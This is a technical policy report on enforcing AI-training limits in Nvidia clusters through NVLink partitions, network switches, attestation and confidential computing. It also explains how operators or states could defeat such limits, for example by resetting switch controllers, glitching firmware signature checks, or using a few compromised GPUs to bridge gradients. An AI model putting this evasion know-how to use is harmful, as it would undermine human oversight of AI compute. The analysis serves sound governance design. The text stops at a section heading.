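# Governing AI training at the level of the cluster: Nvidia's racks, networks and management software

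## How a large AI cluster is wired and managed

Companies train large AI models on clusters, which are thousands of accelerators (chips for AI calculations) joined by networks fast enough for them all to work on a single model. Nvidia, the largest supplier, sells accelerators called graphics processing units (GPUs), along with the racks that hold them, the switches and network cards that connect them, and much of the software that manages them. A government that wanted to limit training could build the limit into each chip or into the surrounding equipment. Limits in the surrounding equipment are an option because no single GPU can train a frontier model, and each one depends on results that arrive over the network. No government or company appears to run a limit of that kind today. Whether one could work depends on what data travels over which cables and who holds the administrator passwords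 for the equipment they connect.

Nvidia's current large systems come as racks of 72 GPUs, called NVL72. The GB200 and GB300 versions use Blackwell GPUs, and the newer Vera Rubin version uses Rubin GPUs. Inside the rack, a scale-up network called NVLink lets the 72 GPUs work almost as one machine. A slower scale-out network joins the racks into a cluster. For this network, Nvidia offers InfiniBand, a technology from supercomputing, and Spectrum-X, its own line of Ethernet products.

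### One training step

Suppose a developer is training a language model on a few hundred NVL72 racks, with a full copy of the model in every rack. A step starts when each copy receives its own batch of text. Each GPU multiplies the incoming data by the weights it holds. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and a model often has a trillion or more of them. This arithmetic moves data only between the chip and its own memory, so none of that traffic crosses a network. A Rubin GPU's memory runs at 19.2 terabytes per second (TB/s), according to Nvidia's specification page for the rack.

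No GPU holds the whole model, so the GPUs in a rack combine partial results over NVLink many times per step. They do this during the forward pass, as the model predicts the next piece of text, and during the backward pass, as the software works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The backward pass produces a gradient, a number for every weight that gives the direction and size of the correction.

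Each rack now has a different gradient, because each copy of the model processed different text. The racks average their gradients over the scale-out network, every copy applies the same correction, and the next step begins. The cluster periodically writes to storage a checkpoint, which is a complete saved state of the run.

Engineers divide this work in four main ways, and large runs usually combine them. Data parallelism gives each copy of the model a different share of the text, and the copies exchange gradients over the scale-out network. Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic of a single layer across several GPUs, which must then exchange results at every layer, so engineers keep it on NVLink. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different GPUs and passes intermediate results from one GPU to the next, which involves little enough data for the scale-out network to handle.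 Expert parallelism is for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token (a word or piece of one) uses only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. It puts different experts on different GPUs and creates heavy traffic on NVLink, since every GPU may have to send tokens to every other.

Nvidia's article on NVLink also places data-parallel training on the scale-out network and expert parallelism inside the rack. Nvidia argues that a slow link between experts can cancel the gain from spreading them out. It has an interest in saying so because it sells the fast link, but the engineering point is sound. Developers divide the work this way for efficiency, and nothing physically enforces it. A developer can run expert parallelism across racks and accept the delay, or run data parallelism inside one rack with a small model. Byte counts from a switch therefore don't show which of the four kinds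 of parallelism produced the traffic.

### Why training copies exchange data and inference copies do not

Inference means running a finished model to answer requests. An operator with a hundred racks might load a copy of the model into each and send every new request to whichever copy is free. The copies don't need to exchange data, because the weights no longer change and one copy's computations don't affect what another should answer. The traffic into and out of each rack is mostly text, which is a tiny amount of data for these networks.

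Training copies are not independent in this way. If two racks each applied only their own gradient, their models would differ slightly after one step and greatly after a thousand. The developer would end up with two models, each trained on half the text, instead of the intended single model trained on all of it. The racks therefore have to exchange a correction for every weight, repeatedly, throughout the run.

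Some inference does send data between racks. If a model is too big for one rack, the exchanges between its parts have to cross racks. Operators also split serving into two stages, in which some GPUs process the prompt and send a store of intermediate results (the key-value or KV cache) to other GPUs that generate the answer. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), a teardown of the new rack for the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, describes an additional network that Nvidia now offers just for storing these caches. Low-communication training methods such as DiLoCo, meanwhile, let groups of chips exchange updates only rarely. The section on limits calculates how wide a gap remains between training and inference traffic, and whether a limit fits inside it.

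### The parts, from the tray outward

The compute tray is the basic drawer of the rack. In the Vera Rubin version, each tray holds four GPUs and two ordinary processors (CPUs), so 18 trays hold the rack's 72 GPUs. Chu and colleagues also list eight network cards, one data processing unit and a set of management modules in each tray.

Nine more drawers hold the NVLink switches, with four switch chips in each. About 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack connect every GPU to every switch chip, and all NVLink traffic between GPUs passes through these nine drawers. The switches can also add up numbers from many GPUs in transit, which saves the GPUs from sending everything to each other. Nvidia lists detailed telemetry for each link, and routing that software can change while the rack runs. It markets both as reliability features, for finding a faulty cable and working around it.

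Traffic that leaves the rack for other GPUs goes through a SuperNIC, Nvidia's name for this kind of network card. The current model is the ConnectX-9, and each Rubin GPU has two, at 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) each. The route between GPU and card has changed with every generation. In GB200 racks the data goes through the CPU, while in GB300 racks the GPU connects directly to the card. In Vera Rubin the data goes through the CPU again because, according to Chu and colleagues, the GPU lacks the connections for two cards. Anyone planning to meter traffic in the host computer therefore has to check the rack's generation.

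The data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processors, which can apply network policy separately from the host. Nvidia's DPU, BlueField-4, handles north-south traffic, meaning traffic between the data centre and the outside world, while the SuperNICs carry east-west traffic among machines inside. A feature called Astra extends BlueField-4's control to the SuperNICs. Chu and colleagues expect only a handful of customers to use BlueField-4, mainly CoreWeave and smaller firms that rent out GPUs. The largest cloud companies will mostly fit their own card in the same slot, or a plain ConnectX-9, which is cheaper. This makes BlueField-4 a less useful place to enforce a rule than its design suggests. Nvidia lets customers replace that module, the power delivery and the management modules, but little else in the tray.

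The cards connect to scale-out switches, which are arranged in layers. Racks connect to the lowest layer, and upper layers connect the lower switches to one another. With switches of *k* ports in *L* layers, a network can have at most 2 × (*k*/2)^*L* endpoints. Nvidia's InfiniBand switch has 144 ports of 800 Gb/s. If an operator pairs them into 72 ports of 1.6 terabits per second (Tb/s), three layers can connect up to 93,312 GPUs. If the operator instead builds two parallel networks, or planes, and connects every GPU to both through separate 800 Gb/s ports, three layers can connect up to 746,496. Chu and colleagues think the two-plane design will be more common for InfiniBand, and Nvidia's reference designs for some of its Ethernet switches use eight planes. A meter on one plane would therefore miss half of a GPU's traffic in a two-plane network and seven eighths in an eight-plane network.

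These switches are also the part that buyers most often get from companies other than Nvidia. Meta, for example, plans to connect its Vera Rubin racks through switches with Broadcom chips.

Storage and management traffic have their own networks or share one with other traffic. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) describes two Meta clusters of about 16,000 and 8,000 GPUs, in which Ethernet carried scheduling and storage traffic and a separate InfiniBand network carried gradients. The hardware is several generations old, but clusters are still divided this way. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, by nacicankaya, explains that an inspector would learn very different things from each network. The general-purpose Ethernet carries little data, but that data is the most meaningful, including training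 scripts, prompts and answers. On the storage network, an inspector could see which datasets a job reads and when it saves weights. The network between GPUs carries huge volumes of raw numbers. Some data centres run the general-purpose and storage networks through shared switches, which makes them harder to watch separately. Clusters usually also have a slow network for managing the hardware. It connects to a small controller in each tray that can read temperatures, update firmware or cut the power even when the main computer is off.

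The scheduler is the software that decides which job runs where. Meta's clusters used Slurm, an open-source scheduler from scientific computing. A user submits a job and requests a number of GPUs. Slurm checks the request against the project's quota and starts the job only when all the GPUs are available at once, which engineers call gang scheduling. As a result, one broken part can idle thousands of GPUs until the job restarts from its last checkpoint. Large runs therefore save their state regularly, and these saves are visible on the storage network.

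The larger of the two clusters received about 7,200 jobs a day. Jobs of around 4,000 GPUs made up less than 1 per cent of jobs but 12 per cent of GPU use. A rule about large runs would therefore apply to few entries in the scheduler's records. However, those records only include what the user asked for and where the job ran, not what the program did.

### How fast the links are

The published figures are easy to misread because Nvidia quotes NVLink bandwidth in bytes per second with both directions added together, while network card speeds are given in bits per second for one direction. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* lists the new card at 1.6 TB/s instead of 1.6 Tb/s, which is eight times too high because a byte is eight bits. The table below gives all figures in terabytes per second, with both directions added together.

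| Rack | NVLink, per GPU | NVLink, whole rack | Between racks, per GPU | Ratio inside to outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 NVL72 | 1.8 | 130 | 0.1 | 18 to 1 |
| GB300 NVL72 | 1.8 | 130 | 0.2 | 9 to 1 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 3 | 216 | 0.4 | 7.5 to 1 |

StorageReview's comparison and Converge Digest's *NVLink 6 Becomes the Backbone of Rubin Rack Scale AI Architecture* both give the Blackwell NVLink speed. The figures for speed between racks follow from the network cards, which provide 400 Gb/s per GPU in GB200, 800 Gb/s in GB300 and 1,600 Gb/s in Vera Rubin.

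Many documents still give Nvidia's original NVLink targets for Vera Rubin, 3.6 TB/s per GPU and 260 TB/s per rack, which are higher than the current figures. Amir (2026), in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware*, reported the reduction at the end of October. ServerNews' Russian-language report *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026) compares the old and new values. NVLink bandwidth fell by 17 per cent, while networking bandwidth rose from 0.4 to 0.45 TB/s per GPU.

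That rise probably reflects a change in what Nvidia counts, not a faster link between GPUs. One BlueField-4 DPU at 800 Gb/s, shared among the four GPUs of a tray, provides exactly 0.05 TB/s per GPU. Nvidia's eight-GPU Rubin server went from 1.6 to 1.8 TB/s in the same revision, and a single DPU of that speed would also explain that increase. If so, the capacity that matters for exchanging gradients is still 0.4 TB/s per GPU.

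The last column of the table matters more for governance than the revision does. In two product generations, the links between racks became four times faster, while NVLink's speed rose by only two thirds. The links between racks are still a bottleneck for training, but a weaker one than before. A rule that set its limit as a percentage of port speed would have become four times looser without being amended.

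### What each part can observe and block

The operator, which is either the company that owns the cluster or the cloud provider that rents it out, handles the day-to-day administration of nearly all this equipment. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that devices with Secure Boot, a check at start-up, run only firmware (the lowest layer of code) that carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. An operator can change the settings on such a device but can't easily replace its firmware. In an all-Nvidia cluster, Nvidia is the manufacturer of most of the parts described below.

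| Part | What it can observe | What it can block | Who normally administers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray (GPUs, CPUs and their system software) | The program itself, its data, how busy each GPU is | A program from starting; use of a GPU | Operator; the customer, where it rents whole machines |
| NVLink switch tray | Volume and errors on each link in the rack | Traffic between GPUs in the same rack | Operator, with Nvidia's management software |
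| SuperNIC | Volume and destination of each GPU's traffic to other racks | That traffic, in whole or above a set rate | Operator; sometimes whoever controls the host computer |
| DPU, or the cloud company's own substitute | Traffic with users, storage and the outside world | Connections that break the network policy | Cloud provider, separately from the customer |
| InfiniBand or Ethernet switches | Volume between racks, by source and destination | Links between chosen groups of machines | Operator's network team |
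| Storage network and servers | Datasets read; size and timing of checkpoints | Reading of data, saving of checkpoints | Operator's storage team |
| Management network and tray controllers | Power, temperature, firmware versions | Power to a tray; firmware updates | Operator's data-centre staff |
| Scheduler | Who asked for how many GPUs, for how long, and where the job ran | Jobs over a quota, before or during the run | Operator's cluster administrators |

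## Deciding what a cluster-level rule should require

A regulator could write at least four different rules for a training cluster, each suited to a different part of the equipment. It could cap how many chips work together, or allow inference but not large training runs. It could require only a truthful declaration of what the cluster contains. Or it could require permission that lapses unless an authority renews it.

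### Four rules and where each belongs

A cap on cluster size needs a threshold and a definition of when chips count as working together. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of mechanisms for international AI agreements, covers eight proposals, four of which give thresholds. The lowest hardware threshold, for licensing or monitoring, is 16 H100s (the H100 is an Nvidia GPU from 2022), so a single NVL72 rack would be well over it. The highest, for outright prohibition, is 10^20 operations per second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Unlike a limit on the number of chips, a threshold in operations per second doesn't loosen as each chip gets faster.

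How a rule defines a cluster can matter more than the numerical threshold it sets. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, counts chips as one cluster if they share a location, if the links between their host machines total more than 25 Gb/s, or if they work together over a network. One Rubin GPU's links to other racks are 64 times as fast as that. Because a shared location is enough, an operator couldn't escape the draft's definition by throttling the links between racks in one building. By contrast, US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required cloud companies to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second and 100 Gb/s of networking, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, so slow links would have taken a cluster out of its scope. President Trump revoked the order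 in January 2025.

The network is the natural place to enforce a cap on size, because a switch can block traffic between two groups of machines. Counting the chips is harder there. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that switches and network cards receive information only about the devices directly connected to them. The scheduler's records show how many GPUs each job has, but the operator's staff can edit those records.

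A rule that allows inference but prohibits large training runs should also be enforced in the network, because the two differ in the traffic they send between racks. Inside a GPU they look much alike, since both consist of basic arithmetic, and users can give a job any label they like in the scheduler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) also lists an alternative, a GPU that runs only code an international authority has approved, such as inference with one named model on one type of server. A network limit is cruder because it still lets a developer train whatever fits inside one group of chips. Scher and Thiergart also warn that it would do little if most of the computation for training shifted to generating synthetic data, which is inference.

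The management software is the place to start for a truthful declaration. O'Gara and colleagues note that Nvidia's UFM, which manages InfiniBand networks, and DCGM, which monitors GPUs, already give operators detailed information about a cluster's configuration. They consider software the easiest option for a friendly operator but doubt that it would be secure against anyone else. A GPU could back up the declaration by signing its own measurements with a private key that never leaves the chip. But a GPU left out of the declaration would provide no signature, so someone still has to establish that the declaration lists every GPU.

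The GPU should enforce renewable permission. If a switch enforced it, each rack would keep working on its own after the permission lapsed, and if the scheduler enforced it, the operator could start jobs without the scheduler. The usual design is offline licensing, in which an authority signs a licence for a fixed amount of computation. The chip checks the signature, counts down as it works, and stops or slows drastically at zero. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) notes that the licence can arrive on physical media, so the data centre needs no internet connection. The paper suggests that a firmware version could be ready within a year, but that well-resourced owners might defeat it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a sturdier design that would take years to develop.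 It adds a supervising processor to each accelerator and seals it with the chip in a tamper-proof enclosure.

### From the fixed set to limits in the network

The idea of restricting the links between chips entered US policy through export controls. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs those controls within the US Commerce Department, asked the public for technical ways to exempt restricted AI chips without letting buyers train large models on them. Its example was a product with up to 256 accelerators that could exchange data quickly with one another but communicate with the outside at no more than 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The devices might identify themselves to each other with cryptographic signatures, using keys held in tamper-proof silicon.

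Limiting traffic in one direction is enough to hamper data parallelism, because every group has to both send its own gradient and receive the average. Three NVL72 racks would fit within BIS's 256 accelerators. A limit of 1 GB/s would be severe, since a single Vera Rubin rack can send 14,400 GB/s to other racks.

Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a working paper for the US research institute RAND, used BIS's question as their subtitle and developed the example into a "fixed set", in which only chips authorised in advance can exchange data at full speed and bandwidth to everything else is restricted. Ansari observes that NVLink already provides the fast connections within such a set, but that no mechanism enforces the restriction on bandwidth outside it.

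A set of chips that the manufacturer fixes in advance is hard to maintain because chips and network parts fail regularly in large clusters. O'Gara and colleagues list securely admitting replacements as an unsolved problem. They describe an alternative called an adjustable cap, in which each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any other chip before exchanging data with it, and accepts only a limited number of partners. A regulator can change the limit later, so an operator licensed for a larger run would not need different hardware. However, an attacker who could forge the instruction to raise the cap could bypass the limit without opening a chip. O'Gara and colleagues also suggest encrypting everything that leaves a chip. Whoever hands out the keys would then decide which chips can work together.

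Scher and Thiergart moved the limit out of the chips so that it could apply to accelerators already in use. They divide a data centre into pods of perhaps 128 chips and connect each pod to the rest through special equipment with a physical switch. The switch sets the link to either normal speed, for example 400 Gb/s, or something like 1 Mb/s, which is enough for text but far too slow for gradients (the section on limits covers the numbers). Loading a large model at the slow speed would take months, so the scheme allows normal speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

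Under this scheme, inspectors need to enter the building but never need to see code, weights or data. They would make random visits, watch the switches through security cameras and check the supply of approved cables. Each pod might need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for distributed training. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility as high. In their summary table they estimate that it would take less than a year, and in their appendix less than two years, but neither estimate comes from a trial.

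### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari's paper rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-step feasibility scale. A "near-term" mechanism needs engineering but no basic research, and a "speculative" one is a concept without a clear path to a working version. The table gives the ratings most relevant to the four rules.

| Mechanism | Rule it could serve | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on cluster size through external infrastructure | Size cap; inference only | Near-term |
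| Networking limits built into chips | Size cap; inference only | Speculative |
| Classifying workloads from power and network data | Inference only | Currently deployable with cooperative clouds; near-term against evasion |
| Cloud companies' records of hardware and network layout | Declaration | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation by the hardware | Declaration | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against determined adversaries |
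| Physical inspection | Declaration; checks on any of the others | Currently deployable |
| Licences enforced in hardware | Renewable permission | Requires R&D |

The two network ratings favour Scher and Thiergart's version over the fixed set in silicon. Ansari based the ratings on a review of published proposals, taking the more cautious view where sources disagreed. They cover whether engineers could build the limit, not whether it would work. Al Ramiah and colleagues are pessimistic about whether network limits would work, citing Google DeepMind research in which distributed training reached comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. They would use such limits only alongside something that tracks total computation.

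Ansari also writes that nobody has worked out what bandwidth would prevent frontier training but still permit legitimate high-performance computing. This is slightly overstated, because Scher and Thiergart had already published an illustrative calculation for language models. Their calculation didn't cover scientific simulations, which also need fast links between machines.

### A tenant, an operator and a state

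Much of the disagreement about whether a rule is feasible is a disagreement about who would try to break it. One example of a simple control is a switch setting that limits traffic between racks to a low rate.

A tenant who rents the racks from a cloud company can run any program on them but has no password for the switches, so the tenant can't change the setting. A tenant who wanted to hide a large training run would do better to split the work among several providers. Ansari reports a RAND estimate that a developer could in theory have hidden the training of BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Providers would have to share information about their customers to detect this, and switch settings wouldn't help them do so.

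The facility operator's employees enter the setting, and they can also remove it, edit the log afterwards, or run a cable around the switch. Enforcing the rule therefore requires firmware that only the manufacturer can sign, attestation that an outside party checks, and occasional inspections of the cabling. Ansari expects commercial actors to rely mostly on firmware weaknesses and disguised workloads, and thinks existing techniques can deal with these in principle. However, the H100's security features were designed for customers sharing a cloud, and they don't protect the GPU from physical attacks.

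A state that owns the facility can do all of that and has more time. Its laboratories can open a chip, probe it for keys or edit its circuits. It can also try to plant a backdoor at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. It can keep inspectors out, and no court will fine it. Against a state, Ansari gives up on making hardware tamper-proof and aims instead to make tampering leave evidence, on the model of nuclear inspections. Scher and Thiergart assume the opponent is a state, which is why they include cameras and cages that a cloud company enforcing its own terms of service would not need.

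### How many devices someone has to trust

An example cluster of 100 Vera Rubin NVL72 racks has 7,200 GPUs. The parts described in the previous section determine how many of its devices must be trustworthy in each case. For the links out of the racks, the count assumes two InfiniBand planes and 144-port switches with half their ports connected to the racks.

| Where the rule is enforced | Devices to trust | What one compromised device opens up |
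|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 7,200 | One GPU's links to other racks, 0.2 TB/s each way |
| SuperNICs | 14,400 | Half of one GPU's links, 0.1 TB/s each way |
| DPUs that control the SuperNICs | 1,800 | The links of the four GPUs in one tray, 0.8 TB/s each way |
| NVLink switch chips | 3,600, in 900 trays | A path among the 72 GPUs of one rack, at 1/36 of normal NVLink speed |
| Switches at the end of the rack uplinks | 200 | Half of one rack's links, or a bridge among 72 racks, depending on the wiring |

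Not all of these are interchangeable. The NVLink switches carry no traffic between racks, so they can only enforce a cap below 72 GPUs. The DPU figure assumes a BlueField-4 in every tray, which most of the largest cloud companies are not expected to buy. Going further out reduces the number again. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) places its monitoring at the data centre's connection to the outside world, but traffic among racks in the same building never passes that point.

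It costs less to verify and protect a smaller number of devices. Inspectors could examine and seal each of 200 switches, and a manufacturer could afford better protection for each. The operator could also replace a broken GPU without asking anyone to authorise the new one.

The drawback is that a compromised switch does more damage, and how much more depends on the cabling. If each switch serves a single rack, compromising one lifts the restriction on half of that rack's links, which is of little use while the other 99 racks remain restricted. In a common layout called rail-optimised, each switch connects to one GPU in each of many racks, so a single compromised switch with 72 ports facing the racks could let 72 racks exchange gradients.

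Enforcing the limit in 7,200 GPUs is less safe than it sounds, because an attacker needs to compromise only one GPU in each of the 100 racks. O'Gara and colleagues describe an attack in which a few compromised devices act as a bridge and carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate. The GPUs in a rack can combine their gradients over NVLink, so one compromised GPU can send the result for the whole rack. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, the gradient is 2 TB. A rack would take 33 minutes to send it under BIS's limit of 1 GB/s, but one compromised GPU could send it in 10 seconds. An unrestricted rack needs about 0.14 seconds, but 10 seconds is fast enough for training, especially if the racks exchange updates only every few steps.

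This weakens one of Ansari's reassurances, that even a state could not afford to open and edit thousands of chips one at a time. An attacker would need to edit only a hundred chips to defeat a limit on bandwidth. The reassurance still holds for a licence that each GPU enforces for itself, because a compromised GPU frees only its own computing power, and an attacker who wants the whole cluster has to defeat all 7,200.

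## Enforcing the rule inside the rack, at the NVLink switches

The switches inside an NVL72 rack already control which GPUs can exchange data over NVLink. Cloud companies use this feature to divide one rack among several customers. A regulator could use it to limit how many GPUs work together, as long as the operator couldn't undo the setting.

### How 72 GPUs become one machine

Nvidia calls the set of GPUs connected by one NVLink network a domain. In the GB200 NVL72, which Nvidia's public guides cover in most detail, the domain is the rack. After the power comes on, the GPUs can't use NVLink until software on the switches has found them and set up routes.

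Every switch tray ships with Nvidia's switch operating system. An administrator turns on a program called the NMX-Controller on one of the nine trays, and that single copy manages all the rack's NVLink switches. Nvidia's *MNNVL User Guide* (2025) warns against running a second. The administrator then enters the expected layout, such as one chassis with 72 GPUs, four to a tray. If the controller finds more chassis than that, it enters an error state until someone corrects the configuration and restarts it, according to Nvidia's *NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*.

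Two programs then set up the network. The subnet manager, which Nvidia adapted from InfiniBand, discovers the GPUs and switches, assigns addresses to their ports and writes the forwarding tables that each switch chip uses to direct data. The fabric manager works with the GPU driver to initialise the GPUs and configure their routes.

The last step is to divide the rack into partitions. A partition is a group of GPUs that can reach one another's memory over NVLink but not that of any GPU outside the group. Nvidia (2025) explains in its partition guide for the GB200 that the controller assigns each GPU a partition key, and only GPUs with the same key can communicate. A GPU belongs to one partition at a time, and no partition can extend beyond its domain. By default, the controller puts every GPU it discovers into a single partition. If the administrator turns this off, no GPU can use NVLink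 until someone creates a partition, which takes a few seconds.

A job that spans several trays also needs a service called IMEX, which arranges shared memory by sending messages over the ordinary Ethernet network. Each compute tray stores the other trays' network addresses in a local text file, so that list would be a poor place to put a limit.

### Who can change the settings

Nvidia's manual for the switch operating system lists three ways for administrators' software to connect to the controller: unencrypted, TLS (the protocol that secures websites) and mutual TLS, in which the administrator's computer must also present a certificate. Without that certificate, the controller has little way to verify who is sending it commands, because the opening message contains only a version number and a name that the client chooses. The documentation's example of a name the controller would reject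 is a blank one. The setup example in the user guide uses the unencrypted mode. A later edition of Nvidia's manual labels a configuration without encryption as one for a "non-secure environment" and shows how to turn on mutual TLS.

Even mutual TLS authenticates only the administrator's software. The documented setup steps don't require a GPU to prove its identity with a signature before it joins. The controller identifies a GPU by its slot in the rack or by a 64-bit number assigned at manufacture, like a serial number.

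Nvidia's partition guide distinguishes the administrator, who creates partitions, from the tenant, who runs jobs in them. The administrator can use the switch's command line and the controller's programming interface, while the tenant has monitoring tools that display a GPU's partition number and link status but can't change either. The output of those tools is weak evidence for an inspector, because they can keep displaying an old "success" status after the administrator has removed the GPU from its partition.

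A tenant today therefore could not get around a limit on partition size, but the operator could, by resizing a partition, resetting the controller to factory settings, or restarting it in a mode that erases the saved partitions.

Partitions can also fail to isolate two GPUs that share a CPU. In a GB200 tray, each CPU is shared by two GPUs, and a feature called Extended GPU Memory lets both use part of that CPU's memory without going through NVLink, even if they are in different partitions. Nvidia recommends keeping such pairs in the same partition or turning the feature off, so an inspector checking a partition that splits a tray would also have to check that setting.

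Training continues if the controller stops. If the controller or its fabric manager restarts, running jobs keep exchanging data over NVLink, and the fabric manager restores the partitions from a saved record. Rebooting a switch tray, however, aborts the running job, and the GPUs need a reset before they can use NVLink again. If a tray fails in a single-rack system, every GPU in the rack loses access to NVLink but can still work on its own.

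Nvidia has designed Vera Rubin to avoid even these interruptions. Nvidia's article on NVLink lists switch trays that technicians can replace while the rack runs, and a fallback for routing if the controller fails. These features would also keep a rack running after a regulator's permission lapsed, unless Nvidia changed the firmware to treat a lapse differently from a fault.

### Admission limits, attestation and traffic counts

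An operator can already refuse extra GPUs by turning off the default partition and creating one of the permitted size. In its standard configuration, the default partition also stops adding new GPUs as soon as an administrator creates, changes or deletes any partition. A GPU that arrives after that can't run a workload until someone assigns it to a partition.

To make the limit binding on the operator, Nvidia would have to store the maximum in firmware and accept only changes signed by the regulator. The switch chips would also have to reject forwarding tables from any other manager, or the operator could run a modified controller. Both changes look possible without new chips if the existing ones can check signatures securely. However, Petrie and Aarne describe an attack that disturbs a chip's voltage while it checks its firmware's signature, so that it accepts unauthorised code. The firmware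 would also need to count accelerators of every make, because Nvidia's NVLink Fusion programme lets other companies' chips join the network.

Requiring attestation before a GPU joins the network would replace the serial number with a cryptographic check. The controller would send the GPU a random number, and the GPU would use its private key to sign that number and a measurement of its firmware. The controller would check the signature against Nvidia's certificates and a list of licensed GPUs, and only then assign a partition key and routes. Nvidia already fuses a private key into each Blackwell GPU during manufacture, but admission to the network does not yet depend on a valid attestation report.

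An unlicensed GPU could cheat this check by forwarding the random number to a licensed GPU elsewhere and returning that GPU's answer as its own. To prevent this, the signed report should include the key that encrypts the NVLink connection, so that only the GPU that signed the report can use the link. Hopper GPUs, the generation before Blackwell, could not do this in their multi-GPU confidential mode, which leaves NVLink unencrypted.

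Counting traffic is the easiest of these controls to start with. The switches already collect telemetry for each link, and the controller can list every port, its state and the device at the other end. The controller also notifies subscribed computers when a partition or the topology changes. An inspector's computer could subscribe, but the notices would come from software that the operator runs. New firmware could have each switch sign its own counters.

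An inspector could learn little about a job's purpose from byte counts, because mixture-of-experts models create heavy NVLink traffic in both training and inference. Telling the two apart would require samples of the data itself. At full speed, more than 100 TB/s crosses the switches in a Vera Rubin rack, counting each byte once, so keeping even one byte in a million would fill roughly 10 TB of storage a day for each rack.

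Nobody appears to have built the firmware versions of these controls, so the last two columns of the table are engineering judgements.

| Control | Shipping today | Possible by firmware | Needs new silicon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse GPUs above a set number | Partitions that the operator sizes | A maximum that only a regulator can raise | Stronger protection against physical attack |
| Require attestation before a GPU joins | Signing keys in GPUs; signed reports for customers | A controller that withholds routes until the report passes | Link encryption, on GPUs that lack it |
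| Count traffic | Telemetry for each link | Counters that the switch signs | Probably nothing |
| Sample the data | Nothing documented | Probably too slow at these speeds | Circuits in the switch that copy and store samples |

New circuits in the NVLink switches would take years to become widespread. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designers would need one to four years to add new hardware to all leading accelerators, and that older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier development. If Nvidia began now and its switches followed the same schedule, the new circuits would become dominant between 2030 and 2034.

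### What confidential computing proves and hides

Confidential computing is hardware protection that keeps a customer's program and data secret even from the company that owns the machine. Its coverage of NVLink has grown over three generations. On eight-GPU Hopper servers, Nvidia supports attesting all eight GPUs and their four switches, but leaves the NVLink traffic unencrypted to improve performance.

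Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink at close to full speed, but software support came later. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported being unable to use NVLink in confidential mode on eight GPUs, and later confirmed that it worked with driver version 590. Anyone relying on the feature should therefore check a cluster's driver version as well as its GPU model.

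Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to the whole rack. StorageReview calls it the first rack-scale platform to do so, with encryption on every bus across the CPUs, the GPUs and the NVLink domain. Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions* says that performance is close to that of an unencrypted system and that customers can verify the devices through attestation. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories*, a trade report, lists 11 cloud providers adopting Nvidia's confidential computing, including CoreWeave and Microsoft Azure. This is all product information, mostly from Nvidia, and none of it tests whether the protection withstands an operator trying to break it.

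Encryption could help prove how a cluster is configured, because a GPU without the right key can't read the data. The list of key holders then doubles as a list of the GPUs in the job. Petrie and Aarne turn this into a procedure for forming a cluster:

1. The developer declares which devices will communicate.
2. A security processor at each accelerator asks an outside authority for permission to send data to the devices on its list. The request can include limits on bandwidth or time.
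3. The authority returns a certificate and the approved devices' public keys.
4. Each security processor creates a session key for its own outgoing data and sends it, encrypted, only to the approved recipients.
5. The recipients check the approval and load the key.

Someone could still connect an unapproved GPU to the network, but it couldn't decrypt the data it received. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting all NVLink traffic on an H100 would take about 3 per cent of the chip's computing power if it had no dedicated encryption circuits, so the overhead isn't a serious obstacle. But the switches can't add up gradients in transit if the data is encrypted in the ordinary way. The operator must either give up that feature or give the switches keys too, in which case they need the same attestation as the GPUs.

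Nvidia's system currently serves customers who want assurance that the cloud provider can't see their models, but a regulator needs assurance about the customers. Attestation can establish that 72 genuine GPUs are running approved firmware in confidential mode, but their signed reports don't show whether the GPUs are training a model or serving one.

Encryption makes that harder to discover by other means. A tap on the copper cables would record only scrambled data, and the cloud provider's staff would lose access to programs and data they might have checked. The volume and timing of the traffic remain visible. Even unencrypted NVLink traffic is not easy to inspect. According to the reply in another forum thread, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, someone with physical access could read it on Hopper, but NVLink is proprietary and equipment to decode it may be hard to obtain. A regulator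 that wanted to see the data would need either keys from the developer or approved checking software running inside the protected environment.

### Why an NVLink limit doesn't cap a frontier run

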